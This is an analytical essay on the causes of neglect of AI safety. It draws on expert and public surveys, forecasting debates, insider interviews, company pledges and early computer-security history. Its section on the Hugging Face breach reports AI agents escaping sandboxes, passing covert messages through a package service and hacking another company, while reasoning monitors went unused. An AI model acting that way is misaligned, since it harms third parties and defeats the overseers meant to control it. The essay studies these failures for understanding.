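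| Coherent extrapolated volition (having AI pursue what a wiser humanity would want) | 77% | 80% |
| Machine learning algorithms | 0% | 0% |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 0% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | 41% | 44% |

Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in his detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. About another 16% knew a little about it, and some of the rest had at least heard the name.

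The table also shows why a vocabulary test can exaggerate ignorance. About two-fifths of these experts were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, the standard idea of choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training data. Many must have trained models that way without knowing the term. Similarly, 51% of respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, although 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, an argument for much the same conclusion.

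On the substance, respondents were divided:

| Statement | Agree |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AI better than the best scientists is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
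| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% |

The 77% who thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks is less reassuring than it looks, because 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have held both views. They may take the subject seriously but think it gets enough attention. The 17% gives little sign of hostility to safety work. Industry respondents were the least likely to call safety work a waste of time, though there were very few of them.

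Field believes that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Among people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. But the first group contained only about 25 people, so 15% is about four of them.

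Even this weak correlation may not mean that knowledge causes concern. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. The sample also includes safety researchers, who are both worried and well-read, and a handful of them could produce much of the correlation. In Field's results, they scored about 1.7 points lower than other respondents on whether the risk is overstated. Suppose, using partly invented figures, that they make up 8% of respondents and score two points higher than everyone else on a five-point familiarity scale with a standard deviation of 1.3. These two differences alone would produce a correlation of about −0.17, even if knowledge had no effect on anyone else's concern.

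AI Impacts' data also give some reason to doubt that ignorance is the main reason for low estimates. People who had hardly thought about advanced AI did not give a lower median than the whole sample, although comparing medians can't rule out a modest effect.

To separate cause from correlation, Field randomly assigned each participant one of four texts and asked about the same beliefs before and after they read it. The first was an essay by Stuart Russell on the alignment problem, and the second was Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which warns about several technologies. The third came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of very rapid progress in AI. The fourth, for comparison, was a *Wired* article about preventing the misuse of AI, which mentioned neither extinction nor human-level machines.

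Participants liked Russell's essay best. On average they became slightly more concerned after reading, but none of the texts produced a statistically significant change. One participant objected that Aschenbrenner's kind of argument extrapolated naively from a graph. Another complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

This is some evidence against the hope that a good article will clear up confusion. But only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, or about 22 for each text. If individual changes of opinion had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, an invented but reasonable figure, Field could have measured each text's average effect only to within about a third of a point, so he could easily have missed a real change of a fifth of a point. A few minutes' reading is also a weak test of what a longer course or conversation might do.

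### Fear among the public

SmarterArticles describes an October 2025 Yahoo News survey of 1,770 American adults by YouGov. In the survey, 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it would probably become too advanced for humans to control. Of those who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful.

A poll commissioned by Politico ran from 13 to 15 September 2026, days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Kommersant reports that 63% of respondents saw a real risk that AI would destroy humanity, with 17% calling this almost certain, 20% a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The poll also found that 48% wanted to pause the development of advanced AI and 31% wanted it to continue.

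The increase from 53% to 63% in a year could reflect the different questions the two polls asked rather than a rise in fear. Someone who sees a moderate risk of extinction may not think extinction likely, so she could have been counted in the second poll's 63% but not in the first poll's 53% without changing her mind.

Supporters of both parties share this fear. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) divides its 2,064 respondents by their 2024 vote, and 17% on each side considered destruction almost certain. The two sides differed more about a pause, which 58% on the left and 44% on the right wanted. This may be because they trust different politicians or differ in how much they worry about China.

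Some of this fear may be shallow. In Coleman and colleagues' surveys, the median American put the chance of human extinction from any cause this century at 5%. That is hard to reconcile with most Americans believing, in any strict sense, that AI alone will probably destroy humanity. Some may expect it to happen after 2100, but many may be using "somewhat likely" to express unease rather than a probability. The form of the question affects how worried people appear.

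The evidence of general unease about AI is firmer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 10% of American adults were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life. In 2025, Pew found that 56% of AI experts expected AI to benefit the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public (Portfolio). If support for AI safety depended only on how the public feels about AI, it should not be lacking. But AI ranks low when pollsters ask people to name the country's most important problems.

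### How a field misjudges its own opinion

A researcher who privately wants more safety work may keep quiet because she thinks her colleagues would disapprove. If many researchers misjudge one another in this way, most of a field can hold an opinion that each of them thinks is unusual. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

Julian Michael and colleagues looked for such mistakes in a 2022 survey of 480 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with language. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, they asked respondents to give their own views on disputed questions and to guess what other respondents would say. One question was whether scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field. Respondents guessed that 47% would agree, but only 17% did. They also underestimated how many colleagues valued linguistic theory and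 work with other disciplines.

Enthusiasts for scaling may have seemed more common than they were because their work attracted the most attention. People could misjudge concern about AI safety in the same way. It could seem rare if a few prominent scientists mock the risk, or universal if a few warn of extinction. In the same survey, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, so at least some people in the field took such ideas seriously.

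To see how this could cause neglect, suppose 70 of the 100 members of a department want more safety research, but each will propose it only if she thinks at least half of her colleagues agree. If they all guess that 30 agree, nobody proposes it, and the silence seems to confirm their guess. They have noticed the risk, reasoned well and care about it, but they are wrong about how many of their colleagues agree. Publishing the true number might be enough to change what they do. The British lawmakers who hesitated to sign ControlAI's statement until others had may have been in a similar position.

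Nobody has shown that this happens with AI safety on a large scale. To find out, AI Impacts could ask researchers to guess what share of their colleagues want more safety research and compare their guesses with the actual figure, 72%.

### A questionnaire that could separate the explanations

Existing surveys mostly measure how worried people are. To explain neglect, a survey would also have to cover what people know, what would change their minds, and what they would do if others acted too. It should sample researchers, company staff, officials and the public separately, since the causes of neglect probably differ between these groups.

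A survey could begin by asking what worries people about AI, before mentioning catastrophe. It could then test their knowledge by describing ideas instead of naming them. For example, it could ask whether a robot told to fetch coffee might have a reason to prevent people from switching it off. If the survey also listed technical terms, including a made-up one would help catch respondents who claim to know more than they do.

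Next, respondents would estimate the risk of a catastrophe and say how high it would have to be before they supported much more spending on safety. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and her threshold at 1% simply disagrees with the people who are worried. Someone with the same threshold who puts the risk at 5% but still opposes the spending has some other reason, and the survey should include a question about it.

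Researchers could test for motivated reasoning by writing a weak argument in two versions, one concluding that AI is safe and the other that it is dangerous, and randomly assigning each respondent one of them. People who were merely careless would accept both versions equally often. If people who own shares in AI companies accepted the reassuring version much more often than the alarming one, and other people didn't, that would suggest that the shareholders' financial interests affect their judgement. But shareholders may have bought shares because they already expected AI to go well, so a better study would also measure opinions before people acquire a stake.

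A survey question about competition should keep the safety measure the same and change only what rivals do. Researchers could ask staff at an AI company whether they would support a three-month delay if no other company delayed, if every other company promised to delay, and if inspectors could verify that the others had. Suppose that 20% would support a delay if their company acted alone, and 65% would if inspectors verified that the others had delayed too. Competition would then explain the reluctance of 45% of the staff, and the 35% who refused in both cases would have other reasons. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a similar arrangement, in which individual researchers pledge to pause under agreed conditions. A pledge would be better evidence than a questionnaire because it would commit people to act.

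The main patterns might look like this:

| Answers | Explanation they support |
|---|---|
| Never mentions catastrophe unprompted and has not come across the arguments | Inattention |
| Knows the arguments and accepts the risk, but prefers to spend on other things | Indifference |
| Accepts weak arguments whichever conclusion they support | Confusion |
| Accepts weak arguments mainly when their conclusion is convenient | Motivated reasoning |
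| Would delay if rivals did, but not alone | Competitive pressure |
| Understands the arguments and puts the risk below her own threshold | Reasonable disagreement |

The table omits deliberate disregard because a direct question would rarely reveal it. Few executives would admit in a survey to knowingly endangering the public for money. Survey researchers have methods for asking about sensitive subjects, and these work best for questions about conduct, such as "Have you ever kept quiet about a safety problem to avoid delaying a release?"

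In a method called randomised response, each person privately rolls a die before answering a yes-or-no question. They must say yes if they roll a one and no if they roll a six, and otherwise they tell the truth. Nobody can tell whether a particular yes was truthful or required by the die, but the researchers can still estimate the share of people whose true answer is yes. Suppose 120 of 500 employees say yes. About 83 of them would have rolled a one, which leaves 37 truthful yeses among the 333 people who had to tell the truth, or about 11%.

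The privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 500 people, the margin of error is nearly six percentage points either way, about twice that of a direct question that everyone answered honestly. Respondents must also trust the method and follow the instructions, and a nervous employee may say no even when she rolls a one.

A list experiment doesn't require a die. Half the respondents see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus the sensitive one. Each person reports only how many of the statements are true of them. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.0, about 10% of the second group have admitted to the sensitive statement. But with 500 people in each half and a standard deviation of one statement, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be zero. A useful estimate would require surveying many thousands of employees.

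Respondents could also estimate how many people in their position would hide a safety problem. They may speak more freely about others than about themselves, but their estimates may be badly wrong, as the language researchers' guesses about their peers' views on scaling were.

None of these methods would tell us much about the few people who run frontier developers. If 30 of them took part in a randomised-response survey and all followed the rules, the rolls of the die alone would make the result uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. Such questions would also miss motivated reasoning, because people can't report a motive they don't know they have.

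## Whether persuasion changes minds and belief changes conduct

Surveys record what people think at one moment. We can learn more about why people neglect AI safety by watching how doubters respond when someone explains the danger, and what people do once they believe it is real. If the cause is ignorance or bad reasoning, a good explanation should help. If belief is enough to change conduct, people who accept the risk should act on it. Where they don't, something else must be holding them back.

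### A tournament and a two-month debate

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and others were superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%.

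Critics thought the tournament was a weak test of persuasion. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about extinction, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. Another critic had noticed no participants with substantial expertise in machine learning.

Rosenberg and colleagues responded with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well and were concerned about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, helped choose this second group.

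The sceptics began by reading essays on AI risk, and most of them later questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. Everyone also debated on a private forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

At the start and the end, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100.

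| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Average before | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Average after | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range after | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, but little of that was due to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited a better understanding of the evidence on how often other species died out after humans appeared. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

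Participants seemed to understand each other's arguments. In a survey at the end, each side could list most of the other side's. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's case left out that group's first argument, which was that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. This omission is serious because the sceptics' own first argument was that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, so each side was placing the burden of proof on the other.

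### Why they still disagreed

The two groups largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. When asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Sceptics expected some important tasks to need humans for a long time, and robots to lag behind software. They also thought killing everyone would be very hard for an AI, and doubted that it would have that goal.

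The groups' forecasts for the longer term were closer. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within a thousand years, and the median sceptic gave a 30% chance.

Participants also looked for developments before 2030 that would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best candidates was a finding by evaluators that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning whether this had happened would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

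This is partly arithmetic. A person's present estimate of a risk should equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. So a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that a discovery will raise her estimate to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that evaluators would find these abilities by 2030, but said such a finding would raise her estimate of the risk about tenfold.

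Some of the disagreement was about whom to trust. Participants considered how their estimates of the risk would change if at least three of five well-known alignment researchers halved their own. The median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, while seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change theirs. Sceptics also put little faith in long theoretical arguments about the future, and more in demonstrations.

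These results are evidence that ignorance doesn't explain these sceptics' views, though either side may still have been reasoning badly. One reader of the summary pointed out that the concerned participants had more reason to be biased, because they would be some of the most important people in history if they were right. The superforecasters had little to lose by raising their estimates to 2 or 3%. But we can't learn much from the experiment about people who have never considered the subject, because Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants who already disagreed strongly. Such participants are probably among the hardest to persuade. British lawmakers, who mostly had no settled view, were much more responsive to ControlAI's briefings.

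The sceptics would not necessarily oppose more safety work either. One said that a 1% risk was high. Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity. The median sceptic put the chance of a slightly larger disaster at 1%. Jones's rough rule partly supports this. In his baseline, a 0.12% risk of extinction would be too small to justify any spending. But a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity gives each person a 0.6% chance of dying, which would justify some spending if the danger were as near as Jones assumes.

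The Forecasting Research Institute reviewed 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, and both underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters had expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason for sceptics to expect advanced AI sooner. It doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction, since someone can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right that people will control it.

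### Conversations with AI researchers

Ordinary AI researchers may be easier to persuade than committed sceptics. In 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers individually about the risks of advanced AI and presented some of the main arguments. In a follow-up five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

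Conversation seems to have done more than the texts in Field's reading experiment, none of which measurably changed average opinion. This may be because people in a conversation can raise their own objections and hear a reply. But the studies are hard to compare. Field measured beliefs before and after reading, whereas Gates asked people to judge the effect on themselves, and some may have overstated it to be polite. Gates's study also had no comparison group.

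Taken at face value, the answers support inattention as one cause of neglect, since a single conversation affected about half of the researchers. They also suggest that belief is only part of the problem, because fewer than a third as many reported doing anything new. A researcher who has changed her mind still needs a relevant project, her supervisor's approval and funding.

### Insiders who already believe

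Many of the people who build frontier AI already believe it is dangerous. In September 2026, the nonprofit Palisade Research published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about one in two, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The Jerusalem Post reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said the companies were racing each other "kind of blindfolded".

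These employees are not a representative sample. Palisade found them through its own contacts, and safety staff are overrepresented. It had recorded 22 interviews but at first published only 12. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious because her employer pays her. Still, the interviews are good evidence that some people work at these companies while believing the industry may kill everyone.

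That doesn't make them hypocrites. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk. If he is right about his work, he is acting on his belief by staying. That is harder to say of someone who believes in a 10% risk and spends her days making models more capable. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* gives several reasons why such people carry on. Some think the benefits are worth the risk, some think nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it, and others expect a rival to build it anyway and would rather get there first.

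Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, stresses the last of these. In NPR's *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026), he compares superintelligence to the ring of power in *The Lord of the Rings*. One company sees another carrying the ring, decides that nobody can stop its rival, and concludes that it must take the ring itself and use it safely. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reports Coxon's claim that Anthropic races because it believes it is the only responsible developer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, such distrust would count as high enmity, which leads teams to take greater risks.

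Some insiders also have motives that evidence about the danger would not remove. Qureshi describes off-the-record interviews with researchers at frontier developers. Some were optimistic about the future or thought AI's development was inevitable. Others feared ending up in a "permanent underclass", and some believed they were building a worthy successor to humanity. A researcher who welcomes that successor could accept every factual claim about losing control and still not want to prevent it.

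The interviews also suggest that company culture discourages caution. Employees told Palisade that their companies celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged restraint. Rosie Campbell, who left OpenAI in 2024, said the company had become more divided into separate groups and its direction was getting harder to influence. In November 2026, at least 24 sources told Axios that researchers could not control the most advanced models, according to Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026). Some of these sources thought executives were out of touch with the danger. If they are right, executives are inattentive even at companies whose leaders warn of extinction. But outsiders can't easily check anonymous complaints, and employees may not know what executives have considered and rejected.

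### What resignations achieve

Some people who believe AI is dangerous do leave the companies building it. Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety in 2024. In June that year, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter warning of the dangers of advanced AI (Burga, 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*). In 2026, the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, and Alex Turner left Google DeepMind after it signed a deal with the Pentagon. Coxon resigned in September. Weeks later, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and wrote in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

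These are a handful of people out of more than 11,000 employees at the leading developers. Others may have left quietly or refused to join. But most employees who fear a catastrophe evidently stay, whether for the pay or because they think they can do more good inside or expect someone else to take their place.

According to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, people close to the negotiations said that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motive for a bipartisan Senate bill on AI safety. It can't have been the only motive, because Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*, written more than a month before Coxon resigned, already describes two of the three senators involved, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, as working on a bill about catastrophic risk. The resignation may have added urgency to work already under way.

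### Promises that became inconvenient

Companies that say they believe in AI safety may not act on that belief when it requires giving something up. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

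OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered 20% of the computing power the company had at the start, not 20% of what it would have later. If a company's computing power tripled every year, to use an invented figure, 20% of the starting amount would be about 2% of the total two years later. OpenAI could probably have spared this much, so it is hard to blame competition alone for the shortfall. Leike's account suggests that safety work lost out to products in everyday decisions. Those decisions could reflect competitive pressure, indifference or deliberate disregard, and it would take internal records to tell which.

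The influence of competition is clearer in written safety policies. OpenAI's, for example, makes an exception for cases where a rival has released a high-risk system. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. A second explanation is that the pledge was naive, because nobody knows how to give such a guarantee. But in that case the pledge required Anthropic to stop training, and the company changed the pledge instead.

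A company that can't bind itself might ask for a law that binds all companies, and Anthropic says it wants one. But in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin criticizes a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. By his account, the bill would let the government halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and a federal court in Washington agreed. Officials would have to prove that the danger was imminent and that nothing milder would work, and the order would expire after 45 days. The bill would also stop states from requiring companies to publish their safety plans. Anthropic may reasonably fear that a hostile government would abuse a shutdown power that was easier to use. Even so, these terms would make it very hard to stop a company in the situation Anthropic's chief executive warns about.

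An outside review also bears on whether belief leads to adequate precautions. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also got the impression, from examples Anthropic had left out of the public version, that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

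This may be partly because the problem is hard. No company knows how to rule out misalignment with confidence, so a company could put in a lot of effort and still fail. Weak monitoring is a better sign of neglect, because companies already know how to do more of it. Anthropic also let METR see evidence that put it in a bad light, which a company intent on hiding its weaknesses would be unlikely to do.

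### The breach of Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a rough natural experiment, because researchers can compare how people behaved before and after it. Safety researchers had argued for years that capable AI might escape its developers' control, and the break-in gave people an example.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how it happened. OpenAI was testing whether its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents worked in sandboxes that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another, but they could install software through a shared package service. They learned to leave messages for other agents there, and found flaws in the service that gave them internet access. Many were stuck on tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and they broke into Hugging Face to get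 the answers. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 took part in the attack, according to SMARTmania's account of an investigation by METR and Redwood Research.

The first message appeared on 12 May, and later that month an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. But when the package service broke down in early July, the leaders who handled the incident didn't know what the messages meant. They had the service rebuilt, and testing resumed. Agents had set up a new message board by 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems three days later. OpenAI's security team didn't realize what was happening until 19 July.

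OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and look for signs of misbehaviour, which could have prevented much of the damage. OpenAI used them on many training runs but not on these tests. It found afterwards that the monitors' current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Inattention explains part of this failure, since people in one part of the company had the knowledge but it did not reach those who needed it. But OpenAI had also chosen to run the tests with fewer safeguards, and said in its first statement that it did so to measure the models' full hacking ability (OpenAI, 2026). That is a sensible reason to remove the safeguards that make a model refuse to hack, but not to leave its reasoning unmonitored. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, calls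 the breach a foreseeable failure of private decision-making. The published evidence fits haste and overconfidence in the sandbox better than a conscious decision to endanger other companies.

### What changed afterwards

The table compares the responses of OpenAI and the American Congress. OpenAI's column relies on the company's own account from August.

| | OpenAI | Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Before the breach | Monitored the reasoning of many models, but not in these tests | Had passed no general law on AI safety |
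| Statements | Called the breach a "warning shot" | Senators from both parties questioned OpenAI and held a hearing |
| Plans and proposals | Automatic shutdown of agents after severe alerts | Bills on emergency shutdown, control of agents and a ban on superintelligence |
| Completed changes | Required monitoring for training and tests of its most capable models that use tools; paused some training | No new AI safety law by early December |

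Within weeks, OpenAI required more monitoring, tightened its networks, moved staff to safety and security, and shut down the research model most responsible for the breach. As of 26 August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI said the work had significantly delayed its research. In September, Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work, joined its board and safety committee, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

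OpenAI found that it could monitor its tests and accept a delay even though competition had not eased and its rivals were still developing new models. Competitive pressure therefore can't have made these precautions impossible in June, though it may have made them seem too burdensome for a danger that still looked theoretical.

This supports inattention as a cause of neglect inside OpenAI, but besides informing the company, the breach made carelessness riskier for it. OpenAI now faced angry senators and, from late September, a lawsuit that sought to bar its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. A purely selfish company might have made the same changes. The changes may also be temporary, because a company may relax once scrutiny fades. OpenAI's later release of Astra is a possible sign of this.

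The behaviour of other developers could help distinguish between these explanations. If they extended their own monitoring after reading OpenAI's report, that would suggest they had learned something from it, since they had suffered no scandal of their own. There is some reason to doubt that they did, because the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) that companies have often not deployed safeguards on models they use internally. But Chan and Manning may have been describing the period before the breach, and a proper comparison would need dates for each company.

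Politicians responded quickly but finished much less. President Trump had already set up a voluntary system for vetting advanced models in June. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which named the breach as an example and would require developers to be able to shut their systems down (*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*). In September, other members announced a bill on AI agents and a ban on superintelligence, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Two days is very little time to write a bill, so Lieu and Moran may already have had the idea and seen a good moment to introduce it.

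The Senate Commerce Committee postponed its work on AI bills because its members could not agree. The House had only one week in session between the September warnings and the midterm elections. Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation, and Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators at a 30 September hearing disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead. Sam Altman declined an invitation to testify.

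The burst of proposals suggests that many legislators had not taken the danger seriously until they saw an example. Several things could explain why none of the proposals passed: some legislators doubted the threat, others worried about China, and four months is a short time for Congress even when most members agree. The states had acted earlier. Illinois followed California and New York with its own safety law in 2026, the first to require outside auditors. In September, the legislators who wrote those three laws asked AI companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)).

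Lack of public interest became a weaker excuse for congressional inaction on AI in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Democrats, who won both houses, have promised to investigate AI companies. But some of their incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special House panel on AI, reportedly because it would take work away from their own committees. They may be sincerely concerned about AI and still delay legislation to protect their committees' jurisdiction.

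## What the history of computer security shows

Congress is often slow, so we can learn little from a few months without an AI safety law about why people neglect the subject. The neglect of computer security has a much longer record. In the early 1970s, experts working for the American military described how attackers could take over computers and how designers could prevent it, but most of the industry did little about it for three decades. The rival explanations for the neglect of AI safety all have counterparts in this history, and we know how it turned out.

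### The warnings of the early 1970s

The first computers ran one job at a time, so their owners could protect them by locking the door and checking who came in. By the late 1960s, many people could share a machine through distant terminals. The Defense Department asked a task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation how to keep secrets on such a system. In the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), the task force concluded that existing technology could protect a computer if all its users had security clearances and worked at guarded terminals, but not if it was open to uncleared users on unprotected lines, which is roughly how the internet later worked. The task force wanted the Pentagon to influence designers to build security in "before the fact".

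Ware also doubted that companies would solve the problem unprompted. In a separate paper, *Computer Data Banks and Security Controls* (Ware, 1970), he warned that a company running a data bank for profit "may not know nor care" what its clients did with personal files. He wanted safeguards in place before data banks became common.

The consultant James Anderson, who had served on Ware's task force, then led a study for the Air Force. His *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) explained that most systems gave users some protection from one another's accidents but almost none from a deliberate attack. A system that could withstand faulty programs might still fail against hostile ones, which was easy to overlook.

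One of his examples shows how hard it was to secure a system piece by piece. The operators of a Honeywell computer knew that users might try to break in, so they stopped ordinary users from programming the machine directly and removed several features from its version of the Fortran language. But testers found a remaining instruction that made the computer treat a list of numbers as a program. They used it to read other users' names and passwords, which the operating system had left behind in memory. A simple cure was to erase memory after each use, but this took computing time, and Anderson wrote that "most users are unwilling to pay this penalty".

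Security had been a main design goal of Multics since 1965, and it was the most secure operating system on the market. When the Air Force offered Honeywell, which sold Multics, a project to make the system more secure, Honeywell at first declined because it considered Multics secure enough already. Two Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, broke into Multics to show that it wasn't, and published their results in 1974.

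Karger and Schell (2002) recall in *Thirty Years Later* that they also planted a trap door, a hidden way past the controls, in the copy of Multics that developers used at MIT. They made it harmless. Honeywell unknowingly delivered it to the Pentagon, and although the published evaluation contained a hint about it, nobody found it for about another year.

The demonstration persuaded Honeywell to strengthen Multics. But Karger and Schell thought that a system exposed to professional attackers needed to be rebuilt around a security kernel, a small core that checks every access to data and that experts can verify. Work on a kernel began, but an Air Force command ordered it to stop in August 1976. By Karger and Schell's account, the work had been successful, cheap by military standards and popular with users in the Army, Navy and Air Force.

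### How a buffer overflow works

A buffer is memory that a program sets aside for data, such as a name that someone types in. If the program doesn't check the length of the data, any excess overwrites whatever is stored next to the buffer. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in C, the language in which Unix and much of Windows are written. A program reserves 100 places, numbered 0 to 99, and the number 5 is stored just after them. If the program writes a 7 in place number 100, nothing stops it, and the 5 becomes a 7.

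An attacker can not only change a number but also make the computer run their own instructions. When a program runs a subroutine, it stores in memory the location where it should resume afterwards. Someone who sends too much text to a nearby buffer can overwrite this with the location of their own instructions, hidden in the same text. When the subroutine finishes, the computer carries out those instructions.

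James Anderson had described a similar flaw in 1972. One operating system had a routine that copied data between the user's part of memory and the system's part without properly checking the addresses, so a user could overwrite part of the operating system, insert a program there and "seize control of the machine".

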